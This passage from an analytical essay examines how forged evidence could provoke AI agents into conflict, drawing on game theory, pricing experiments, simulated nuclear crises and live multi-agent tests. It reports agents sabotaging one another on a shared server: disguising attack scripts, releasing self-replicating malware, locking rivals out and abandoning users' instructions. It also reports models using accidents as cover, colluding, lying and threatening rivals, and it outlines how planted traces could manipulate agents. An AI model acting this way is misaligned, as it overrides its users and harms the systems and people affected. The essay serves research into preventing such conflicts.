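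Even so, two of the findings suggest that automated retaliation would be risky. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker took control of the defender's own monitoring tool and sent commands through it, so the attacker's actions looked like normal administration. An automated system that relied on those records could blame the wrong party even if nobody had forged a message. One defender also caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively, and another locked itself out. An agent that makes such mistakes in its own network could do more damage if it had permission to attack someone else's.

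### AI as an investigator

AI may also help defenders expose a false flag. In a scenario from the Modern War Institute essay, an outsider floods social media with false evidence that a state is moving its nuclear missile launchers. The essay notes that AI systems built to detect fakes might identify the source before the other state reacts. Software may also help prevent misreadings when no one has faked evidence. In a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analytic software reportedly helped to clarify activity at Pakistani military bases, which made it less likely that routine movements would look like preparations for a nuclear strike.

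Defenders also have the advantage of being able to observe their own networks, where an intruder leaves more evidence the further it goes. In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, differences between the imitated groups appeared only in the later stages of an attack. A defender that can safely watch an intruder for longer might therefore learn more about who it is, although a better impostor would be harder to distinguish even then.

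In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviews the arguments about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders and finds no single answer. He expects AI to help with some aspects of cyber conflict and make others harder.

When a defender is deciding whether to retaliate, an AI investigator's confidence matters as much as its accuracy. Balassone and colleagues cite research by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models were inconsistent and overconfident when attributing attacks, especially when they had few labelled examples. A model that is right 70 percent of the time can still be useful if it reports 70 percent confidence, because a defender who requires 75 percent confidence would not retaliate. If it reports 95 percent instead, the defender will retaliate and will hit the wrong party 30 percent of the time.

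### Waiting before striking back

A defender can avoid some mistakes by waiting before it retaliates. Baliga and colleagues write that retaliation can stop an attack in progress, build a reputation that deters future attacks, and satisfy a desire for revenge. Only stopping an attack requires speed, and a defender can often do that without knowing who is behind it. In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, the most effective defence was to change the preset passwords on security tools before the attack began. An agent could take protective steps like this immediately and delay any punishment until investigators had examined the evidence.

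A victim may take a long time to discover the real cause of the damage. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme, damaged centrifuges at Natanz for more than a year while Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by other Iranians. European security researchers eventually discovered the worm.

Waiting is also harder when a state fears that a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate. The Modern War Institute essay warns that some nuclear forces may have to decide within minutes, before anyone could expose a false flag. AI advice could speed up or slow down the decision. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI system's recommendations. Such a delay would give a wrongly accused state more time to answer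 the accusation, though military planners may see it as a weakness.

Restraint weakens deterrence less if the defender can commit to a policy in advance. Baliga and colleagues find that when the defender commits to its best policy, no attacker attacks more often than it would without that commitment. Under that policy, the defender retaliates more often after some signals but may retaliate less often when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In an essay on US policy, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not.

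The owner of an AI agent could commit to such a policy by building it into the agent and publishing it. But an outsider could then study the rule and produce just enough evidence to trigger retaliation, much as it could time forgeries to pass the threshold of Au and Nau's filter. To make this harder, the owner could publish the punishment but keep the details of the evidence test secret.

Milder retaliation would do less harm to a wrongly accused party. In the model, however, giving the defender a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence, because the defender may use it in place of a stronger one. Adding a weapon at least as destructive as the existing one never weakens deterrence. But the model assumes that the innocent party doesn't strike back. When it might, a response the defender can reverse has an obvious advantage.

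### Leaving the decision to a person

In their essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva suggest that "proper human oversight and escalation-management protocols" could keep rival states' cyber agents from escalating against each other. A person can notice that an attack makes no political sense, or call the other side before responding. Requiring human approval also slows an escalation that two agents might otherwise complete in seconds.

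The 2016 incident shows the limits of this safeguard, since Asif, a government minister, threatened a nuclear-armed state because of a false story on a website. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously because, according to the Modern War Institute essay, it lacked institutional checks. A person who approves an agent's recommendation may add little if all their information comes from the agent. People also tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias), and stress and fatigue make checking harder. Human approval is more likely to catch a false flag if the person has an independent source of evidence and enough time to use it.

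Governments also differ in how senior an official must be to decide on retaliation. Baliga and colleagues note that changes to US policy reported in 2018 gave the commander of US Cyber Command authority over many decisions about cyber retaliation, with little need to consult other agencies. This speeds up the response but leaves fewer people who might question the evidence.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

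In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes for the news site Axios that some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Accounts published between September and November show how much remained undecided:

- **20 September.** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. ABC News (2026) described the system as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security.
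- **25–26 September.** After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.
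- **3 October.** The United States was still planning to propose an emergency notification system, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, which suggests that the summit had settled only the principle.
- **10–12 November.** Before another summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* added that he gave no start date and no details of how the two sides would handle alerts.

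A channel like this would be most useful for accidents. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese network by mistake, the United States could report it before Chinese investigators guessed at the motive. The report would be credible because a state has little to gain from falsely admitting such a failure.

A false flag is harder to deal with because the accused state can only deny responsibility, and a guilty state would do the same. A denial is more useful if the accused state can support it with evidence, such as records that conflict with the forged ones. By talking, the two states might also learn that each had suffered attacks that seemed to come from the other, which would suggest a third party was involved. Even an unconvincing denial could give the other state time to investigate.

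According to EconoTimes, the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, an American model followed the profile of a Chinese hacking group. If a third country imitated a Chinese group this way in a real attack on the United States, American investigators might blame China, while China would have no incident to report. The channel would then help only if the United States could also use it to ask about an attack it had suffered. The channel would also need to be secure, because both governments would have agreed to take its messages seriously, and an outsider who could forge them could send a false admission or threat.

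## Injected betrayals in games between AI agents

An experimenter can simulate outside interference by replacing one agent's move with a hostile one and recording how the other agent responds. The hostile move actually happens, as it would if an outsider had hijacked the agent, so the victim is right about what the other agent did. These experiments test retaliation and recovery, but not whether an agent would believe forged evidence of a hostile move.

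### A forced price cut

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020) had two simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table of how profitable it estimated each price to be in each situation. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. A situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations.

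Over hundreds of thousands of periods, the random trials faded out and the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In each of 1,000 sessions, the researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and let both programs continue with the strategies they had learned.

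A price war followed, but in most cases it ended after five to seven periods and prices returned to their earlier level. The other program cut its price by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it in more than 95 percent of cases, by 3 to 4 percent on average.

These programs would usually recover from a forged price report too. Suppose an outsider makes firm A's price look low to firm B for one period. B cuts its price in the next period, while A, which saw nothing unusual, keeps its price high. Both firms then see the same real prices, in which B has undercut A. Each program looks back only one period, so the pair now behaves exactly as if an experimenter had forced B to cut its price. Two tit-for-tat players also look back only one period, but they would take turns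 defecting forever. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the pricing programs learned to restart cooperation because random trials kept disrupting it during training.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such programs and checked where every situation led. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices, so no single forgery could have done permanent damage. The programs took about five periods on average to recover from a forced price cut, so an outsider who wanted to keep prices down would have to interfere every few periods.

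Other pricing algorithms may be easier to disrupt. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a case in which the algorithms can also settle close to the competitive price. They return to the high price after smaller forced deviations, but after others they settle at the low one.

### Retaliation against a friendly move

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price war as punishment, partly because both programs cut their prices even further after a small forced cut. They think a system that was merely returning to its resting point would be unlikely to do this.

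Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute this. They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. They also paired the trained programs with a scripted grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation.

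Their calculations also suggest that the threat of a price war is a weak deterrent. A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best long-run plan against the same partner would have raised a program's profit by 17.5 percent on average. On this view, prices stay high because the programs have stopped trying alternatives.

This dispute matters less to an outsider than to a competition authority, because the outsider only needs such programs to react. It could start a price war between them with almost any unexpected price, even one that looked generous. A filter that searched incoming reports for signs of hostility would let a report of a generous-looking price through.

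### Price wars without suspicion

Firms in a cartel often can't see what the others are doing. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter explained how a cartel could survive anyway. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and then sees only the market price, which may be low because another firm overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then produce competitively for a fixed time before restricting output again.

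No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows that. They still fight price wars, because if they blamed low prices on weak demand and did nothing, firms could profit by cheating.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma can show how long the wars have to be. Treat them as average scores, and suppose there is a 90 percent chance of another round. The price is low in 10 percent of rounds when both players cooperate and in 60 percent when one defects. After a low price, both players defect for *T* rounds. Let *v* be how much more a player expects to earn by starting in cooperation than by defecting with the other player forever. Then

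*v* = 2/(0.1 + 0.09(1 − 0.9^*T*)).

A defector immediately gains 2 points but raises the chance of a war by 50 percentage points, which loses it 0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^*T*) × *v* points on average. This loss is 1.96 points with three-round wars, slightly too little to deter defection, and 2.36 points with four-round wars, which is enough.

An outsider could start such a war by pushing the price down, perhaps by cancelling orders or selling goods of its own. The pair would lose up to 16 points in each four-round war. Neither player would have to believe that the other had cheated, although retaliation after a false signal usually depends on that mistaken belief. Both players could be certain of each other's honesty and still have to fight, unless they had evidence of the interference that a cheat could not fake.

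### Language models in cloned markets

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same theory to explain that firms may pass up a profitable price cut because it could set off a price war. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether language-model agents would fight such a war. They copied a running market, including each agent's history and notes, then forced one agent to cut its price in one copy and left the other copy alone.

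This design addresses the problem that the agents might have fought anyway, because any difference between the copies should come from the forced cut. The comparison is cleaner for models that the researchers ran themselves, where two undisturbed copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. For models they reached through OpenAI's servers, the copies matched in only 23 to 45 percent of calls, which made the results noisier.

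A rival may also lower its price simply because a lower price is now more profitable. A seller that cared only about current profit would follow a forced cut by 29 to 44 percent of its size, so only a larger response suggests retaliation. These are some of the results:

| Pricing agent | Rival's price cut as a share of the forced cut |
|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 130% |
| GPT-5.2 | 101% |
| gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI | 23% |
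| Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a seller that undercuts | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that clearly retaliated, and it matched the price cut rather than going lower. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in its written reasoning in 46 percent of responses. Other models did so in up to 16 percent of responses but never retaliated, so an agent's talk of retaliation is poor evidence that an outsider could provoke it to retaliate.

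The last two rows of the table come from copies of the same small model, trained differently. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned almost the same profits. A forced price cut had no effect on one pair, but in the other the rival matched it, and 77 percent of the cut remained eight periods later. An outsider who saw only prices and profits could not tell which pair could be provoked into conflict.

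In two of the nine runs that trained an agent against the undercutting seller, copies of the resulting agent kept undercutting each other until their prices reached or fell below cost, even though no move was forced.

The results for GPT-5.2 may also depend heavily on the instructions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* describes an experiment that gave the model the same persona written as prose, a bullet list or a table. Changing the format moved its cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's rate by 1 point.

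### A betrayal followed by a concession

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang had two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play a production game, and forced both a betrayal and an attempt to repair it. Each agent chose how much to produce and earned *x*(15 − *X*), where *x* was its own output and *X* was the total for both agents. Both began at the competitive quantity of 5. Agent 1 cut its output first, Agent 2 followed, and by round 5 each produced 3.75, which maximized their joint profit.

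In round 6, the experimenters set Agent 2's output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75. Agent 1 retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the experimenters set Agent 2's output to 2.5 as a concession, and Agent 1 returned to 3.75. The profit formula gives these values for each combination:

| | Agent 1 produces | Agent 2 produces | Agent 1's profit | Agent 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
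| Competition | 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal with no response | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Betrayal with retaliation | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Concession | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

Yao and colleagues describe the retaliation as punishment, but it barely reduced Agent 1's profit. Agent 1 earned 21.9 by choosing a quantity of 5, and its most profitable response to 5.625, about 4.7, would have earned it 22.0. An agent that had stopped expecting cooperation might also have chosen a quantity near 5, since both agents chose 5 at the start.

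The evidence is also very limited, because Yao and colleagues show one run of this test and don't say how often they repeated it. For cooperative play in their other game, they prompt agents to match a low bid and to punish exploitation in the next round. If the agents in this game had similar instructions, the test shows mainly that Gemini can follow them.

The recovery depended on a concession that the experimenters made on Agent 2's behalf. An agent framed by an outsider would see no reason to apologise, and it would score 6.25 points less by conceding than in a round of cooperation. Conceding may still be worthwhile if a forgery has started a long fight, because one concession from the innocent party could end the fight before either side finds out who was responsible.

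As in the prisoner's dilemma, Agent 1 could tell from its own profit that a report of the other agent's move was false. This check is weaker with more than two agents. When the agents saw only total output, they didn't learn to cooperate reliably and sometimes behaved erratically.

### Strategies written in advance

A language model can also write a strategy once, which then runs as ordinary code. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 each of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turned them into Python programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10 percent chance of being switched to its opposite.

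The table shows the average score per round when cooperative strategies from the same set played each other:

| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, revised after self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised after self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
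| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 points despite the errors, so most of Claude's losses under the first two prompts came from how its strategies responded to them. Those strategies averaged about 2.06 points, less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players average in the long run.

Claude's strategies often compared their total score with the opponent's. That may have contributed to the problem, because one accidental defection puts the victim 5 points behind. Claude's strategies did much better when the prompt described a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms. Willis and colleagues suggest that this helped the model allow for accidents.

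Noise also tended to help aggressive strategies spread. The researchers simulated small populations that started with equal numbers of each type of player, and in which successful players replaced unsuccessful ones. With Claude's self-criticised strategies, aggressive players took over in 16 percent of simulations without noise and 37 percent with it. Willis and colleagues think noise helps hide aggression, since a victim can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. Forged defections could create the same doubt.

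These errors were random and the moves were real, so the tournament covers retaliation and recovery after accidents. An outsider that could read such programs' code would have an extra advantage, because it could test forgeries on a copy before using one.

### Mistaking retaliation for hostility

Once two agents are fighting, each may forget that the other was only responding. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* shows how this can happen inside one model's reasoning, though the study injected no betrayals. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, and saw only the last ten rounds. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence to measure which strategy it attributed to its opponent and what it was likely to do.

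Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model started every conflict between them. As rounds of mutual defection filled the visible history, the model increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a player that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 73 percent in the last ten, although cooperating would have earned more.

More reasoning often led to worse moves. The probability that the model would choose the best move against tit-for-tat fell from 71 percent before it began to reason to 35 percent after it finished. In almost 95 percent of the rounds where its final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same chain of reasoning.

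Part of the mistake was unavoidable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a record of the last ten rounds looks the same whether the opponent is tit-for-tat or a permanent defector. An outsider could exploit this by prolonging the mutual defection until the record no longer included any cooperative rounds. A longer record would help, and so would an occasional cooperative move, because only tit-for-tat would reciprocate.

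### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a simulation of nuclear crises that included accidental escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose a real one, which could be different. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war.

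With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player learned that it was an accident. The opponent saw a hostile act and had to guess whether it was deliberate, as it would if an outsider had hijacked a weapon or an agent. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

The models sometimes treated their own accidents as an opportunity. Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", since the opponent didn't know it was an accident. GPT-5.2 thought an accident might make it look willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use a similar impression to keep territory. In another game, though, Claude worried that an accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

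These responses matter for false flags because a state framed by an outsider might prefer to keep the frightening reputation that the attack gave it rather than deny responsibility. The victim would then lose its best chance of learning that it had blamed the wrong party.

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen moves already close to that level, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to the maximum. Both games had deadlines, and GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with deadlines than in open-ended ones.

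In Payne's simulation, the players' memory of old moves faded, except for betrayals in which an opponent had gone far beyond its announced intention. An accident could easily look like a betrayal, so a single accident might affect the rest of a game.

The simulation does not show how much the accidents contributed to escalation, because Payne did not run the same games without them. The models also escalated readily on their own. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of games, and no player chose even a small concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Claude backed down in one game after recognising that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, but in another it escalated despite recognising a dangerous spiral.

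### When breaking trust helps other people

Agents that trust each other can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Even without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

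Breaking up such an arrangement would lower prices for every customer, so provoking a conflict between the sellers could be a public good. Competition authorities already encourage distrust among the members of human cartels by offering leniency to the first to confess.

Anthropic did not test ways of breaking the collusion, but the other pricing experiments suggest that the effect of a false price report would depend on why prices were high. If each seller matches the lowest listed price, one false low listing could bring down all their prices. If the sellers follow fixed rules that ignore their rivals, as many of Tran and Yu's agents did, a false report would have no effect. Sellers like Calvano and colleagues' programs would cut prices for a few periods and then raise them again.

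Changing the sellers' partners may work better, and it requires no deception. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with partners from other training runs, the average price fell from 67 percent to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. The programs could not learn during this test. In an earlier version of the test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning, and collusive profits fell sharply at first, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A marketplace might get a similar benefit by bringing in new sellers or making existing ones retrain their agents.

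A buyer could also get some of the effect of a forgery through honest price competition, by persuading one seller to offer a real discount and then showing the offer to the others. This would give the other sellers a reason to cut their prices, but they could check the offer, and the seller making it would have agreed to it.

There are several reasons to be wary of using forgeries to break up suspected collusion. The outsider may be wrong about the collusion, because high prices can also come from agents that misread their market. A price war might bankrupt the weaker sellers and leave customers with less choice later. False listings would mislead honest buyers who rely on the same board. The competing buyer who broke up the clinics' glove deal could also claim to be fighting a cartel, since the clinics had agreed to buy together.

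Protecting agents from provocation can also protect harmful agreements. Signed messages and forgiving strategies would make it harder to sabotage the clinics' joint order, but also harder to break up a sellers' cartel. A signature can show who sent a message, but someone still has to judge whether the agreement it protects harms anyone else.

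## Three coding agents fighting over one server

In the pricing games and simulated crises, researchers or their software usually made the hostile move. In another experiment from its August 2026 study, Anthropic instead gave three agents incompatible jobs and watched how they treated each other. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a backend, the part of an application that users don't see, written in the programming language Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript.

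Only one version could replace the original, so at most one agent could finish its job. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay about the experiment, notes that the researchers also gave the agents root access, or full administrative control. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

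### From an overwritten program to sabotage

Suppose the Rust agent installs its version, and the Go agent, which has no information about the Rust agent, replaces it. The replacement isn't an attack, but Anthropic found that every model it tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals'. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and released self-replicating malware.

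They also disguised their code. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 gave an attack script a harmless name so that it would look like a system health monitor. A copy of the older Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would treat it as that agent's own backend. Some agents made malicious code look as if it belonged to another agent.

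As in the glove deal, the suspicion that started the fight soon came true, because once the agents began retaliating, they really were obstructing each other.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never settled.

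Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but that figure counts only the final outcome. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace.

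Truces became possible when the agents recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised in files or commit messages, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8, which had hidden a background program (a "daemon"), wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

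In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest instead, comparing how well the application performed in each language. One Rust agent proposed an objective test partly because it expected to win, and it reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that this kind of truce fails two of the three users. No outcome could have satisfied all three, but the agents could have let people decide whose instructions to follow.

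### Why the agents assumed the worst

The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler, quoted in TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), says two agents could cause a security incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". "Paranoid" is a little unfair to the agents in this experiment, because another agent had got in their way and they were mistaken only about the reason.

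A player in the prisoner's dilemma who sees a move correctly knows whether it was cooperation or defection, but an agent on a shared server can see exactly what happened and still not know whether it was hostile, because ordinary work can look like an attack. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system for running jobs and had no way to communicate. To get their own jobs through, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent whose jobs kept failing could easily have taken the flood for sabotage.

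An agent that habitually assumes hostility makes errors in only one direction, as a forger does. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each mistake 1 percent of the other's cooperative moves for defections, but always recognise a real defection. Neither of their two chains of copied moves can recover once it has turned to defection. After *n* rounds, each player still cooperates with probability *p* = 0.99ⁿ, and its expected score for the next round is 1 + 3*p* − *p*². These are the average scores per round:

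| | Over 100 rounds | Over 1,000 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players misread 1% of all moves | 2.62 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Players misread only cooperative moves, 1% of the time | 2.47 | 1.25 | 1 |

In the long run, this one-sided error does as much harm as an outsider with unlimited forgeries.

### What a planted trace could add

No outsider interfered with the server, and the agents' goals conflicted. The experiment is therefore evidence that agents can misjudge each other's intent, retaliate and escalate, but not that a third party can provoke them into doing so. It also doesn't show that the agents would have fought if their jobs had been compatible.

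Each of the three agents was a third party to any conflict between the other two. If the Rust agent made its malicious code look like the TypeScript agent's, the Go agent might retaliate against the wrong rival, as a state might after a false-flag attack. Anthropic does not report whether this happened. In its examples, the agents seem to have disguised their code to protect it from removal, not to start a fight between the other two.

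Planted evidence would add little at the start of this experiment, because the agents already assumed the worst. It could matter more between agents with compatible jobs, such as one that maintains a backend and another that maintains the website using it. They have no reason to fight, but a forged record of one agent deleting the other's files could give them a reason.

A new truce could also be vulnerable. The agents made peace through written notes, and an outsider with the same access to the server might be able to alter those notes or add new ones. The outsider could then stage another attack in the name of an agent that had just apologised. The others would readily believe that agent was responsible, since it had admitted to sabotage a few minutes earlier.

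Agents do act on messages they find in shared systems. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), by Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the attack, one of OpenAI's agents used filenames to set up a hidden message board. Other agents used attack methods they found there, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The messages were genuine and led the agents to cooperate. Anderson suspects that the agents who found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence. An agent that already suspected a peer might be just as receptive to a forged accusation.

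A planted trace can misstate who deleted a file without containing any instructions, and the agent's own assignment then gives it a reason to respond. Resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, may therefore not help much. This may be true even for Mythos 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it had the best result up to then on an outside test of such attacks.

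A forgery would also make it harder for the agents to make peace. The agents in the experiment could explain their quarrel by comparing instructions. If an outsider had started it, they would find no conflict between their instructions, and the accused agent would have nothing to apologise for. But learning that the accused agent had no motive for sabotage would be a good reason to check the evidence again.

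### An experiment with a real outsider

To test provocation directly, researchers could give two agents compatible jobs on one server and plant the evidence themselves. They would compare four versions of the same run:

| What happens | What the agent finds | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Normal records | How often the agents fight anyway |
| One agent's program stops | No explanation | How often it assumes sabotage without being told |
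| One agent's program stops | A forged record blaming the other agent | How much the forgery adds |
| One agent's program stops | An accurate record of a routine restart | Whether an innocent explanation keeps the peace |

The researchers would record whether the affected agent blames the other, whether it retaliates, whether the other strikes back, and whether the fight continues without further forgeries. If the forgery raised the share of runs with retaliation from 10 to 24 percent, 120 runs of each version would give a better than 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

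Researchers could also start with Anthropic's original design, wait for a truce and then plant evidence that one agent had broken it. Mythos 5 would be a good subject because nearly all its runs reached a truce. The researchers would leave some runs alone after the truce to see how often it broke down without interference.

Both tests should include agents built on different models. Copies of one model may find it easier to understand each other's reasoning and reach a truce, but they may also all make the same mistake. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, agents that could communicate still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A planted trace that many copies can read might provoke all of them at once.

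### Whether better models would solve the problem

The results for Mythos 5 are encouraging because an outsider gains less from starting a fight if the agents soon end it. In another test from the same study, newer models also coped better with a lying scout. But researchers created the conflict behind the 98 percent figure and tested only Claude models, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would make peace elsewhere.

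Anthropic also says the Mythos models often locked out other agents before resolving the conflict, so a settled conflict doesn't show that the models held back. It concludes that more capable models "can take forceful actions more quickly". A server's owner can restore a disabled account, but a deleted database or a missed delivery may be harder to put right.

An agent can also attack its rivals without thinking badly of them. One copy of Mythos Preview considered cutting off the other agents' access even though it recognised that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would leave the server unusable. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware of crossing a line. Correcting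 a false accusation may therefore not be enough to stop an agent that still sees its rival as an obstacle.

Training agents to stand up for themselves could make this worse. Anderson reports that after Anthropic began training Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to other training specific to business. It left both out of Opus 4.8's training, and the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also warns that as training makes agents more eager to complete their tasks, smaller mistakes could start conflicts, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

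An owner can limit the damage without making the agents better at judging each other. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends denying worker agents root access, which would have made the lockouts much harder. Fowler, in TechRadar, wants logs to show the information that led to an agent's decision as well as its actions. That could help an investigator find a planted trace after the first hostile act.

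The essay also recommends that the system itself stop work and call a person when agents repeatedly overwrite each other. This would have interrupted the fight over the server early. But an outsider who could fake a few overwrites could trigger the same halt. If it only wanted to stop the agents from working together, it would not need to provoke any retaliation.

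## Forged identities and false accusations in live agent networks

The three coding agents fought without outside encouragement. In two tests from early 2026, researchers deliberately interfered with networks of live agents by impersonating people and inventing accusations. Some agents believed them and a few took hostile action, but the researchers do not report any accused agent retaliating.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

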